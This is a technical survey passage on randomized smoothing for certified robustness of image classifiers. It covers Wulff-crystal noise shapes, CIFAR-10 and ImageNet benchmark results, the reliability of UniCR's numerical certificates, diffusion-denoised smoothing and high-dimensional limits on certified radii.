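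Some of the formulas still require numerical integration. For power-law noise with cubic level sets, the ℓ1 radius is again a constant times ρ − 1/2, but the ℓ∞ radius is an integral over beta-type distributions. These integrals depend only on ρ, the scale and the number of dimensions, so their values can be stored and reused for every network and every image of the same size.

Researchers still use these methods. For certificates that take less computation, Zargarbashi and colleagues use the closed formula for Gaussian noise and refer to Yang and colleagues' method for other kinds. They need a bound on the vote after an attack of a given size, rather than a radius. The differential method gives this bound too. One integrates 1/Φ_q upwards from the current error probability until the integral equals the size of the attack. The upper limit of integration is then the largest error probability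 the attack can cause.

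## The Wulff crystal: which noise shape suits which norm, 2020

The level-set and differential methods calculate a radius for a given noise distribution. Yang and colleagues also asked which noise to choose against a given adversary. They first solved the problem for uniform noise, where only the shape of the region it is drawn from has to be chosen, and then for other densities. The best shape is a Wulff crystal, which physicists have studied since 1901 as the equilibrium shape of real crystals. It is a cube for an ℓ1 adversary and a ball for an ℓ2 adversary. For an ℓ∞ adversary it is a polytope too complex to use on images, but a ball does almost as well. For general densities, the theorem covers only inputs where ρ is barely above 1/2.

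### Uniform noise and projected area

Let the noise be uniform on a region S of volume 1, so that the probability of any part of S is simply its volume. An attack v moves the noise to the shifted region S + v. As with the uniform cube, the worst base classifier is wrong throughout the newly covered part, so the growth function is

G_q(p, v) = min( 1, p + Vol((S + v) \ S) ),

where (S + v) \ S is the part of the shifted region that lies outside the original one. Only this volume matters, and it equals the volume of S that the shifted noise no longer covers.

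If S is convex and the shift is small, the new part is a thin layer on the side that faces the direction of the shift. Its volume is approximately

‖v‖₂ · A_v(S),

where A_v(S) is the area of the projection of S along v, the shadow that S would cast in light from that direction. In d dimensions, "area" means (d − 1)-dimensional volume.

The answer is safe as long as the layer's volume is below ρ − 1/2, so for ρ close to 1/2 the certified radius is about (ρ − 1/2)/Φ_q. Φ_q is the maximum growth rate from the differential method. For uniform noise, it is the largest value of ‖v‖₂ · A_v(S) over all attacks v of size 1 in the adversary's norm.

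Any noise looks stable if it is wide enough, so Yang and colleagues compared only regions of volume 1 and looked for the one with the lowest worst-case rate.

In two dimensions, we can compare the candidates directly. Each region below has area 1, and the diamond is a square standing on one corner. The entries are the worst growth rates for attacks of size 1:

| Region | ℓ1 adversary | ℓ2 adversary | ℓ∞ adversary |
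|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Disc | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The best noise region depends on the norm that limits the adversary. The square is best against ℓ1 because an attack (a, b) makes errors grow at the rate |a| + |b|, which is its ℓ1 norm. Attacks with the same ℓ1 norm therefore do equal damage in every direction. The disc has the same property for ℓ2, and the diamond has it for ℓ∞.

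The general rule for finding the best region comes from crystal physics. In two dimensions, the best region is a square for ℓ1, where the set of allowed attacks is a diamond, and a diamond for ℓ∞, where that set is a square. Swapping the two shapes in this way no longer works for ℓ∞ in three dimensions.

### Surface energy

A liquid drop of fixed volume takes the shape with the lowest surface energy. Its surface energy per unit of area is the same in every direction, so the drop is a ball. In a crystal, this energy depends on how a face is oriented relative to the rows of atoms. Let H(n) be the energy per unit of area of a face, where n is the outward normal, the unit vector pointing perpendicularly out of the face. The total surface energy of a region S is the integral of H(n) over its boundary.

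In 1901, the Russian physicist George Wulff described the shape with the lowest energy. Each direction n has a plane perpendicular to it at a distance H(n) from the centre, and the crystal W is the region inside all these planes. Faces with low energy lie close to the centre and tend to be large, while those with high energy may not appear.

Wulff gave no proof. Cabré, Ros-Oton and Serra (2013), in *Sharp isoperimetric inequalities via the ABP method*, recount that Dinghas later studied the problem for convex polyhedra, and that Taylor finally proved it for general regions in the 1970s. In their notation, where P_H(S) is the surface energy, the theorem is

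P_H(S) / Vol(S)^((d−1)/d) ≥ P_H(W) / Vol(W)^((d−1)/d).

Equality holds only if S is a shifted or rescaled copy of W, apart from differences of zero volume. *A strong form of the quantitative Wulff inequality* (2015) proves that a region whose energy is only slightly above the minimum must resemble the crystal in both its volume and the orientation of its boundary.

### Building a crystal from the attacks

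In smoothing, the adversary determines the surface energy. When S moves by v, a patch of its boundary with normal n sweeps out new volume at the rate n·v per unit of area if it faces the direction of the shift, and none otherwise. Yang and colleagues average this rate over the vertices of the set of allowed attacks. These are the same corner attacks that the differential method uses. The average rate is

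H(n) = ½ · (average of |n·y| over the vertices y).

The factor of one half appears because vertices come in opposite pairs, and the patch faces only one of each pair.

Their formal definition leaves out this factor, which changes only the size of the crystal. They define a norm ‖x‖_* as the average of |x·y| over the vertices y, and the Wulff crystal as the unit ball of the dual norm. This ball is the set of all points z with z·x ≤ ‖x‖_* for every x, which is the region that Wulff's planes enclose.

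When the number of vertices is finite, there is also a more direct construction. Each pair of opposite vertices, −y and y, is joined by a line segment. The set of all sums that take one point from each segment is called a zonotope, and it has the same shape as the crystal. With two segments, sliding one along the other sweeps out a parallelogram. Sliding the parallelogram along a third segment that points out of its plane sweeps out a solid, and so on.

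For an ℓ1 adversary, the segments lie along the coordinate axes, so the zonotope is a cube. For an ℓ∞ adversary in two dimensions, the segments run from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), so the zonotope is a diamond. In three dimensions, the segments are the four long diagonals of a cube, and the zonotope is a rhombic dodecahedron, which has twelve identical rhombic faces. For an ℓ2 adversary, the unit ball has no corners, so every direction counts equally and the crystal is a ball.

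### Why no other region does better

The proof by Yang and colleagues compares the worst attack with the average one:

1. Adding up the boundary patches gives the growth rate for any shift v, even if S is not convex.
2. This rate is a convex function of v, so it is largest at one of the adversary's vertices. The largest value is at least the average over all the vertices.
3. The average is the surface energy of S, with H as defined above.
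4. By Wulff's theorem, no region of the same volume has a lower surface energy than the crystal. The worst rate of any region is therefore at least the crystal's average rate.
5. The crystal inherits the adversary's symmetries and looks the same from every vertex. Its worst rate therefore equals its average rate, and no other region can have a lower one.

The last step needs a symmetric adversary. The formal theorem requires the set of attacks to be a full-dimensional polytope, symmetric around the origin, with linear symmetries that carry any vertex to any other. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ adversaries meet these conditions. The ℓ2 ball is not a polytope, but the same steps work if one averages over all directions. H is then constant, and Wulff's theorem becomes the classical isoperimetric inequality, by which a ball has the least surface area for its volume. For most other norms, such as ℓ3, the extreme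 points of the attack set are not interchangeable, so the proof does not apply. The region S must also have finite boundary area, because otherwise the growth rate does not exist.

The proof also gives the lowest possible rate. Cabré and colleagues show that a crystal W built with Wulff's planes has energy d · Vol(W), which becomes d · Vol(W)^(1/d) when the crystal is rescaled to volume 1. For an ℓ1 adversary, the average of |n·y| is the ℓ1 norm of n divided by d, and the planes enclose a cube with sides of length 1/d. The cube's volume is d^(−d), so the lowest possible rate is 1, the same as for the square in the table.

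### The ℓ1 adversary in high dimension

The choice of shape matters more in high dimension. For a cube, a ball and a cross-polytope (the ℓ1 ball, which generalizes the diamond), the worst ℓ1 attack changes a single input number.

A cube of volume 1 has a projected area of 1 along a coordinate axis in any dimension. A cross-polytope whose vertices lie at distance a from the centre has volume (2a)^d/d!. Its projection along an axis is a cross-polytope of dimension d − 1, with area (2a)^(d−1)/(d − 1)!. If the volume is 1, this area is d/(2a). Stirling's approximation gives a ≈ d/(2e) for large d, so the area tends to e ≈ 2.72. A similar calculation for the ball gives a limit of √e ≈ 1.65.

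At equal volume, then, errors can grow 2.72 times as fast under cross-polytope noise as under cube noise. But the three regions do not disturb an image equally. A fair comparison requires the same σ:

| Region of volume 1 | Worst ℓ1 growth rate | σ | Radius near ρ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 0.289 | 3.46σ(ρ − 1/2) |
| Ball | 1.65 | 0.242 | 2.51σ(ρ − 1/2) |
| Cross-polytope | 2.72 | 0.260 | 1.41σ(ρ − 1/2) |

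The last column is 1/(growth rate × σ), multiplied by σ(ρ − 1/2). The cube still has the largest radius, but its advantage over the ball falls from 65% at equal volume to 38% at equal σ, because a ball has the smallest σ of any region with a given volume.

The formulas for Gaussian and Laplace noise provide an independent check. Near ρ = 1/2, the Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(ρ) is approximately √(2π) σ(ρ − 1/2), or 2.51σ(ρ − 1/2), the same as for the ball. The Laplace radius is approximately 1.41σ(ρ − 1/2), the same as for the cross-polytope. Gaussian noise has spherical level sets and Laplace noise has cross-polytope level sets, so in high dimension the shape of the level sets determines the radius near ρ = 1/2, and whether the noise has a hard edge or tails makes almost no difference. At ρ = 0.6, the exact radii are 0.35σ for the uniform cube, 0.25σ for Gaussian noise and 0.16σ for Laplace noise.

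### The ℓ∞ adversary

For an ℓ∞ adversary in three dimensions, the worst growth rates at volume 1 are 3.00 for the cube, 2.48 for the octahedron (the three-dimensional cross-polytope), 2.09 for the ball and 1.89 for the rhombic dodecahedron. The octahedron, which is the three-dimensional counterpart of the diamond, does worse than the ball.

Yang and colleagues know of no simpler description of the crystal beyond three dimensions than the zonotope itself. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ ball has 2^3072 vertices, and the construction needs one segment for every pair. The crystal's volume is hard to calculate because it depends on the average absolute determinant of all square matrices with entries of 1 and −1. Yang and colleagues also describe the crystal as hard to sample from and connected to many open problems in geometry.

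However, the crystal is fairly round. In every dimension it fits between two concentric spheres whose radii differ by a factor of √2. For a cube that factor is √d, about 55 on CIFAR-10. The crystal's extent is also nearly the same in most directions. Its extent in direction n is proportional to the average of |n·y|, where y has random entries of 1 and −1. For a typical n in high dimension, n·y is a sum of many small random terms, so it is close to a standard normal variable and the average is about 0.80.

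The sphere bounds alone imply that, in high dimension, the ball's worst growth rate is at most about 13% above the crystal's. Yang and colleagues argue that this gap vanishes as the dimension grows. They estimate the volumes of the crystal and its projection by treating the determinants of random matrices as log-normal, and they check these approximations numerically for moderately large d. The estimate gives both the crystal and the ball a limiting growth rate of √(ed), or about 1.65√d. They call this result a claim rather than a theorem because part of the derivation is heuristic.

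Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the cross-polytope's rate is about 2.17√d and the cube's is d. For CIFAR-10 at equal volume, the rates are about 91 for the ball, 120 for the cross-polytope and 3,072 for the cube. The cube is therefore by far the worst of the three against an ℓ∞ adversary, although it is the best against an ℓ1 adversary. The ball is a reasonable choice against both.

### From uniform noise to other densities

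Most smoothing noise is not uniform, so its density has many superlevel sets instead of one region. The general theorem compares densities whose superlevel sets can differ in shape but have the same volume at each level.

Take any density q₀, and consider all the densities q that satisfy three conditions:

- q is even, meaning that it has the same value at z and −z.
- q is regular, which roughly means that it has a gradient almost everywhere and that both the density and the gradient have finite integrals.
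- The superlevel sets of q have the same volumes as those of q₀.

If the adversary is symmetric in the sense described above, the density with the smallest Φ_q(1/2) is the one whose superlevel sets are concentric copies of the Wulff crystal. Yang and colleagues also extended the theorem to densities with jumps, including uniform noise.

The proof applies the argument for uniform noise to every level set. When the error probability is 1/2, the error budget is just large enough to include every point where the shift raises the density. Evenness ensures this, because a point where the density rises always has a mirror image where it falls. The growth rate for an attack v is then the integral of the positive part of ∇q·v. Its maximum over the vertices is at least its average, and slicing that average into level sets, as in the level-set method, gives

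Φ_q(1/2) ≥ ∫ P_H(U_a) da,

where U_a is the superlevel set at density a and P_H is again the surface energy. Each U_a has a fixed volume, so its energy is lowest when it is a crystal. Concentric crystals minimize all the slices at once, and their symmetry turns the inequality into an equality.

This fixes the shape of the level sets but leaves open how the density should fall off from one to the next. A second theorem addresses this. Let ‖·‖_W be the norm whose unit ball is the crystal. For any k > 0 and any noise whose density depends only on this norm,

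Φ_q(1/2) ≥ (d − 1)C / ( E[ ‖δ‖_W^k ] )^(1/k),

where C depends only on the crystal. For a given spread, therefore, no choice of tail can push the growth rate below this limit. Noise comes close to the limit if its density falls steadily outwards and most of it lies near a single level set. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise is within 0.02% of the limit. The theorem thus supports the earlier finding that moving probability towards the origin gives no advantage when ρ is near 1/2.

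### High ρ, equal σ and learnability

For general densities, the theorem guarantees that the Wulff crystal minimizes the growth rate only at an error probability of 1/2. An input with ρ = 0.99 starts from an error probability of 0.01, and its radius depends on the growth rate from 0.01 to 1/2. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is therefore too broad in describing the Wulff crystal as the shape that determines the best certificate geometry.

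Against an ℓ1 adversary, the best noise shape changes from the uniform cube to Laplace at high ρ. Noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) has cubic level sets and no hard edge, yet its certified radius at ρ = 0.99 is almost the same as the cube's, so the cube's hard edge is not the only reason for the change.

The theorem is also limited because it holds the volumes of the superlevel sets fixed, not σ. A short additional argument removes this limitation for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

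Against an ℓ1 adversary, no even noise has a larger radius near ρ = 1/2 than the uniform cube at equal σ. For an even density, Φ_q(1/2) is at least as large as the peak density of the noise in any single input number. A density with peak m has a root-mean-square size of at least 1/(√12 m), which the uniform density attains. At least one input number has a root-mean-square noise of σ or less, so Φ_q(1/2) is at least 1/(√12 σ), and the uniform cube attains this bound.

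Against an ℓ2 adversary, replacing the superlevel sets of the noise density with balls of the same volume lowers both the growth rate and σ. The best noise at a given σ therefore has spherical level sets. By the second theorem, Gaussian noise is within about 0.02% of the best possible growth rate on CIFAR-10.

Neither argument covers how well a network can learn to classify the noisy images, because ρ is taken as given in the theorems. *UniCR* (2022) searches numerically for noise that scores well on both accuracy and certified radius. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, noise with slightly heavier tails than Laplace noise scored best against an ℓ1 adversary. This is consistent with the theorem, because ρ is high for most of these images and the search covered only noise that is independent across pixels.

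The theorems also assume that the noise is added to the input and has the same distribution for every image. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* interprets them as justifying uniform noise only among additive noises, and obtains better ℓ1 certificates with non-additive noise.

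## Which noise won on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2020–2026

The theorems on noise shape take ρ as given, so finding the best noise also requires experiments with trained networks. In the main comparison, from 2020, uniform noise on a cube clearly performed best against an ℓ1 adversary, and no noise beat the Gaussian against an ℓ2 adversary. Much of the uniform noise's lead came from networks learning more easily under it rather than from larger radii. Since then, better base classifiers have raised certified accuracy far more than new noise shapes have.

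### The ℓ1 results

Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise and each σ, using a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They trained each network on images with the same kind of noise used in certification. They then certified each test image with the standard procedure, using 100,000 noisy copies. Each noise's score at a given radius is its highest certified accuracy over all values of σ.

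Against an ℓ1 adversary, they compared three kinds of cube-shaped noise (uniform, exponential and power-law) with Gaussian noise, Laplace noise and two other noises without cubic level sets. Laplace noise had held the previous record. The entries are certified accuracies in percent:

| Dataset and noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
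| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 28 |

Stability training teaches the network to classify the clean image correctly and to give nearly the same class probabilities for a noisy copy. It helped most at large radii, adding 14 points on ImageNet at radius 4. Pre-training the CIFAR-10 network on small ImageNet pictures added up to 5 points more. The table has no Laplace results with stability training, so the two noises can be compared fairly only in the rows without that training.

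Even that comparison is uneven at large radii, because only the cube-shaped noises had networks with σ above 1.5. Laplace noise can certify an ℓ1 radius of 4 at σ = 1.5 only if ρ is at least 0.99, whereas a ρ of 0.90 would be enough at σ = 3.5. Some of the gap at radius 4 may come from the lack of Laplace networks with larger σ. This is not a concern at radius 1. When *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, the best uniform noise at that radius had σ = 1, which is within the range tested for every noise.

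### Why smaller radii at high ρ did not matter

For inputs with ρ above about 0.95, Laplace noise gives a larger ℓ1 radius than uniform noise of the same σ. This did not hurt uniform noise in the tests, because certified accuracy counts only whether an image reaches a given radius. The radius formulas give the smallest ρ that is enough:

| ℓ1 radius | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
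| 0.5σ | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 1.0σ | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 1.5σ | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 2.0σ | impossible | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Uniform noise requires the lowest ρ when the radius is below about 1.5σ, a condition that can be met by increasing σ. In the repeated CIFAR-10 experiments without stability training, the best σ always put the radius between 0.86σ and 1.25σ. An image then needed a ρ of only 0.75 to 0.86, well below the values at which Laplace noise does better.

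### Easier learning under uniform noise

Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two simpler networks to separate the effect of the radius formula from that of learning. They used a multilayer perceptron, in which each unit is connected to all of its layer's inputs, and AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

At equal σ, the multilayer perceptron was equally accurate under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. Uniform noise still gave the highest certified accuracy, but by a smaller margin than with the Wide ResNet. With AlexNet, ordinary accuracy was much higher under uniform noise than under the other two, and the difference was even larger with the Wide ResNet. Yang and colleagues concluded that uniform noise's advantage came much more from learning than from the radius formula.

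They also tested whether this learning advantage depends on how the noise aligns with the pixels. The advantage shrank when they applied a fixed rotation to each image, treated as a vector of 3,072 numbers. It disappeared when they rotated the noise instead of the images. Rotating the noise mixes thousands of independent random values into the noise on each pixel, which makes that noise nearly Gaussian whatever its original distribution.

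Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to an interaction between the noise, the images and the convolutional layers, but they don't identify a mechanism. The sharp edge of the uniform distribution may play a part. If 25 neighbouring pixels have the same true brightness, the midpoint between their highest and lowest values under uniform noise estimates that brightness with less than half the typical error of their average. No unbiased estimate is better than the average when the noise is Gaussian. A convolutional network compares neighbouring pixels from its first layer on, so it could learn to use this difference.

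The multilayer perceptron provides the best evidence for the theory of noise shape. It learned equally well under all three noises, and uniform noise on a cube still won, as the theory predicts. The exponential and power-law noises with cubic level sets are weaker evidence. After tuning, they matched uniform noise, while none of the noises with other shapes came close. But in 3,072 dimensions, exponential noise with cubic level sets is almost the same as uniform noise on a cube whose width varies by about 2% between draws. A network should learn equally well under both, so the tie does not show how much of their lead over other shapes comes from shape and how much from learning. The experiments thus support the theory's choice of noise for ℓ1, but most of uniform noise's lead on the Wide ResNet has a cause outside the theory.

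### Split noise

A year later, *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* changed the noise to make learning easier still. When uniform noise is wide, most noisy pixel values are equally likely for every true brightness, so the network has to learn to ignore a wide range of uninformative values. The paper's split noise instead draws a random threshold for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, and records only whether the brightness, which lies between 0 and 1, is above or below it. If the threshold exceeds 1, the pixel is set to 1/2, the only value the network has to ignore.

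An attack v changes the noisy image with probability at most ‖v‖₁/(2λ), the same limit as for uniform noise. This holds even if the thresholds are not independent, so a single random number can set all of them. Digital images have only 256 brightness levels, so at σ = 3.5 about 3,100 runs of the network cover every possible case and give an exact vote.

With the better of two training methods for each noise, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 63% at ℓ1 radius 1 and from 27% to 36% at radius 4. At moderate noise levels, the gain came mainly from computing the vote exactly, and at high levels it came mainly from a more accurate base classifier.

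### ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversaries

Under the theory, noise for an ℓ2 adversary should have spherical level sets, as Gaussian noise does. Yang and colleagues tested three alternatives on CIFAR-10: uniform noise on a ball, and exponential and power-law noise based on Euclidean length. None outperformed Gaussian noise, though all performed similarly. In high dimension, all of these noises lie in thin shells around the input when suitably tuned, so a network receives almost the same noisy images from each.

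Spherical noise also did better than cube-shaped and cross-polytope noise against an ℓ∞ adversary, which is consistent with the estimate that a ball is nearly as good as the ℓ∞ Wulff crystal in high dimension. Spherical noises rank the same way for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2, so the Gaussian is again as good as any of them.

### UniCR: certifying and tuning any noise numerically

Yang and colleagues needed a new derivation for each combination of noise and norm. *UniCR*, published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022, replaces these derivations with a numerical search that accepts any continuous noise density and any ℓp norm:

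1. Run the network on noisy copies of the image to get a lower bound on the winner's probability and an upper bound on the runner-up's.
2. Choose a direction for the attack. Draw noise samples, calculate the likelihood ratio at each, and use these values to find the Neyman–Pearson regions for the two classes.
3. Adjust the length of the attack by binary search until the two classes tie in the worst case.
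4. Try other directions and keep the attack with the smallest norm. This norm is the reported radius.

The last step searches the space of directions with particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of trial solutions towards the best ones found so far. The search takes less than ten seconds per image.

The numerical results closely match the exact formulas for Gaussian noise against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversaries and for Laplace noise against an ℓ1 adversary. For independent heavy-tailed noise, the numerical ℓ1 radius is larger than the one from the differential method, which is known to be less accurate for this kind of noise.

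*UniCR* also uses the search to choose the noise. It tunes a family in which each pixel's noise has density proportional to exp(−|z/α|^β), where β = 1 is Laplace noise and β = 2 is Gaussian. One version trains a new network for each noise distribution and scores it by the area under its certified accuracy curve. On MNIST, the best β against an ℓ2 adversary was 2.25, which scored 2.208, compared with 2.198 for Gaussian noise. *UniCR* concludes that Gaussian noise is not optimal for ℓ2, but a difference of 0.01 on 1,000 test images is too small to show this.

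At a fixed σ, changing β also cannot noticeably enlarge the ℓ2 radius unless it raises ρ. The noise is nearly Gaussian along the direction of an attack that changes every pixel equally, so the linear-classifier limit on Zhang and colleagues' noise applies here too.

The other version keeps a network trained on standard noise and tunes α and β separately for each test image. The entries are certified accuracies in percent, first with standard noise and then with tuned noise. The standard noise is Laplace in the first row and Gaussian in the others.

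| Dataset and adversary | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 39 → 46 | 17 → 22 | 10 → 15 | 6 → 8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 39 → 48 | 17 → 27 | 9 → 17 | 3 → 7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 59 → 63 | 46 → 50 | 35 → 37 | 27 → 30 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 59 → 63 | 44 → 49 | 34 → 37 | 27 → 29 |

The ℓ1 baseline on CIFAR-10 is weak. At radius 1 it reaches 17%, and tuning raised it only to 22%, whereas Yang and colleagues had obtained 39% with Laplace noise and 59% with uniform noise. The benchmark tables also leave out uniform noise, the best additive noise for ℓ1 at the time.

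### Whether UniCR's radius is a guarantee

A certified radius must be no larger than the shortest attack that could change the answer. *UniCR* searches for such attacks, but the shortest one it finds may not be the shortest that exists. If the search misses the worst direction, the reported radius is too large and the guarantee is false. In the differential method, by contrast, an inexact calculation only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

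For some combinations of noise and norm, symmetry or a separate proof identifies the worst direction, so the search starts in the right place. Under Gaussian noise every direction is equally bad for ℓ2, and under Laplace noise the worst ℓ1 attack changes a single number. But according to *UniCR*'s supplement, the search also starts from single-number attacks for ℓ2. Under Laplace noise, these are not the worst ℓ2 attacks. At ρ = 0.9, a single-number attack needs a length of 1.14σ to force a tie, while an attack spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image needs a Euclidean length of only about 0.91σ. A search that stayed near its starting point would report a radius about a quarter too large.

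Sampling adds another error, because the supplement's confidence calculation allows each estimated probability to be off by 0.1 and the algorithm does not reduce the radius to compensate. Under Gaussian noise, mistaking a probability of 0.5 for 0.6 changes the radius by 0.25σ.

Tuning the noise for each image causes a separate problem. The calculation assumes that the attacked image receives the same noise as the original, but the procedure would tune the noise again for the attacked image. An appendix to *UniCR* states that certification with tuned noise may be inaccurate if the input has already been perturbed, and that the approximate search may not always give a strict certificate.

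*UniCR* reports, as evidence that its radii are reliable, that none of six attack methods changed any answer on CIFAR-10 at the certified radius. This test could easily miss a radius that is moderately too large. Cohen and colleagues' attacks on ImageNet, for example, mostly failed even at 1.5 times the certified radius. *UniCR*'s radii are therefore best read as numerical estimates, useful for comparing noises until someone proves which attack is the worst.

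### Better base classifiers under Gaussian noise

The methods that made large gains against ℓ2 adversaries still use Gaussian noise. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues placed a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model cleans each noisy copy of the input in one step before the classifier labels it. The two networks together count as the base classifier, so the Gaussian radius formula still holds.

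The cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise, so an ordinary classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) retrained the classifier to handle these images. They adjusted the noise in a noisy training image to increase the classifier's error, cleaned the image and trained the classifier on the result.

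Their CIFAR-10 comparison shows how much the base classifier matters. Every row uses Gaussian noise and the same type of classifier, a ResNet-110, and the entries are certified accuracies in percent at the given ℓ2 radius:

| Base classifier | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Trained against attacks on the smoothed classifier (2019) | 75 | 63 | 52 | 40 |
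| Diffusion model and ordinary classifier (2022) | 61 | 45 | 31 | 23 |
| Diffusion model, classifier retrained on cleaned images (2022) | 70 | 57 | 49 | 43 |
| Diffusion model, classifier retrained on difficult cleaned images (2025) | 70 | 63 | 55 | 47 |

At radius 1, certified accuracy rose from 22% to 47%, whereas Zhang and colleagues gained two percentage points at this radius by changing the noise. Adding the diffusion model alone improved accuracy very little, and most of the gain came from retraining the classifier on the diffusion model's output. At the smallest radius, the 2019 method without a diffusion model still has higher certified accuracy.

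On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached certified accuracies of 74%, 64% and 40% at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 1 and 2. The best Gaussian results in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 comparison were 49%, 37% and 19% at the same radii. The new scores come from only 100 photographs, so each has a standard error of about five points. That is small compared with the improvement since 2020, but about equal to the new method's five-point lead over the 2022 version at radius 1. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also combines a diffusion model with a large pre-trained classifier for ℓ2 certification on ImageNet.

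These gains carry over to the other norms, because a Gaussian ℓ2 radius is also an ℓ1 radius and, after division by √d, an ℓ∞ radius. The 47% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 1 therefore also holds at ℓ∞ radius 4.6/255. Against an ℓ1 adversary on ImageNet, the 2025 Gaussian classifier beats the 2020 uniform-noise classifier with stability training at small radii, 74% to 60% at radius 0.5 and 64% to 55% at radius 1. The uniform-noise classifier leads 48% to 40% at radius 2 and 43% to 29% at radius 3.

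The two classifiers differ in much more than their noise. The 2025 system combines an 87-million-parameter classifier with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, while the 2020 system is a single, far smaller ResNet-50. The diffusion model was trained to remove Gaussian noise, which gives that noise an advantage unrelated to its radius formula. A fair comparison would need an equally strong denoiser trained on uniform noise.

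## Limits in high dimension, 2020

Under Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows. In early 2020, four research groups proved limits which indicate that other noise distributions cannot avoid this. Some of the results bound the certified radius, others bound the amount of noise that a given radius requires, and the broadest covers every smoothing method that uses only ρ. All of them describe how these quantities scale with the number of input values d, so they leave room for constant-factor improvements. The limits also depend on how much noise a classifier can tolerate, which is often more for larger images.

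### The ℓ∞ radius on small and large images

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.99, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius of 2.33 whatever the size of the image. The ℓ∞ radius is 2.33/√d, where d is the input dimension. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4 and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.042, or 10.7/255. On ImageNet, √d is 388 and the radius is 0.006, or 1.5/255.

Much of the work on ℓ∞ attacks uses a budget of 8/255 or 16/255. To certify 8/255 on ImageNet at the same ρ, Gaussian noise would need a σ of 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white.

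The same calculation works for any ℓp norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. For p above 2, the longest attack with ℓp norm r changes all d input numbers by the same amount and has Euclidean length r·d^(1/2 − 1/p). The Gaussian radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(ρ)·d^(1/p − 1/2). For p up to 2, the longest attack changes a single number, and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(ρ) for every d.

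### A limit from a linear classifier

Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each of the d input coordinates. For a large class of such noises and any p above 2, they proved that the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls at least as fast as d^(1/p − 1/2). Gaussian noise achieves this rate.

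If the noise is symmetric around zero, the linear-classifier limit that applied to Zhang and colleagues' noise is enough to prove the ℓ∞ case. For an attack that raises every input number equally, the noise component along the attack has standard deviation σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random variable can be far from its mean, the classifier's boundary is then at most σ/√(2(1 − ρ)) from the input. No valid certificate can therefore exceed the ℓ∞ radius

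σ / √(2(1 − ρ)d).

At ρ = 0.99 this bound is 7.07σ/√d, about three times the Gaussian radius of 2.33σ/√d. With σ = 1, no noise of this kind can certify a radius above 4.6/255 on ImageNet. Most of the gap comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which is loose because it covers every distribution. A sum of many independent values from a fixed distribution is nearly normal, so the actual limit in high dimension is close to the Gaussian radius.

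The argument does not need the noise values to be independent. The variance of the noise along a direction, averaged over all the directions in which an attack raises or lowers every number by the same amount, is exactly σ². At least one of these directions therefore has a variance of σ² or less, and the linear classifier can use that one. So the limit of 7.07σ/√d holds for any fixed noise that is symmetric around zero.

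Some noises give radii far below this limit. For uniform noise on a cube, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d, and on ImageNet it is 0.004/255 with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.99.

In *Completing the Picture*, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved similar limits for the ℓ2 norm when the noise is continuous and symmetric about the origin.

### How much noise a given radius requires

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) fixed a radius r and a gap Δ between the probabilities of the top two classes. They then asked how large the noise must be for every base classifier with a gap above Δ to withstand every attack of size r.

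Any allowed shift must change the distribution of such noise by at most Δ in total variation distance. Otherwise, an attack could change the probability of some region by more than Δ, and one could build a base classifier whose gap is above Δ before the attack and zero after it.

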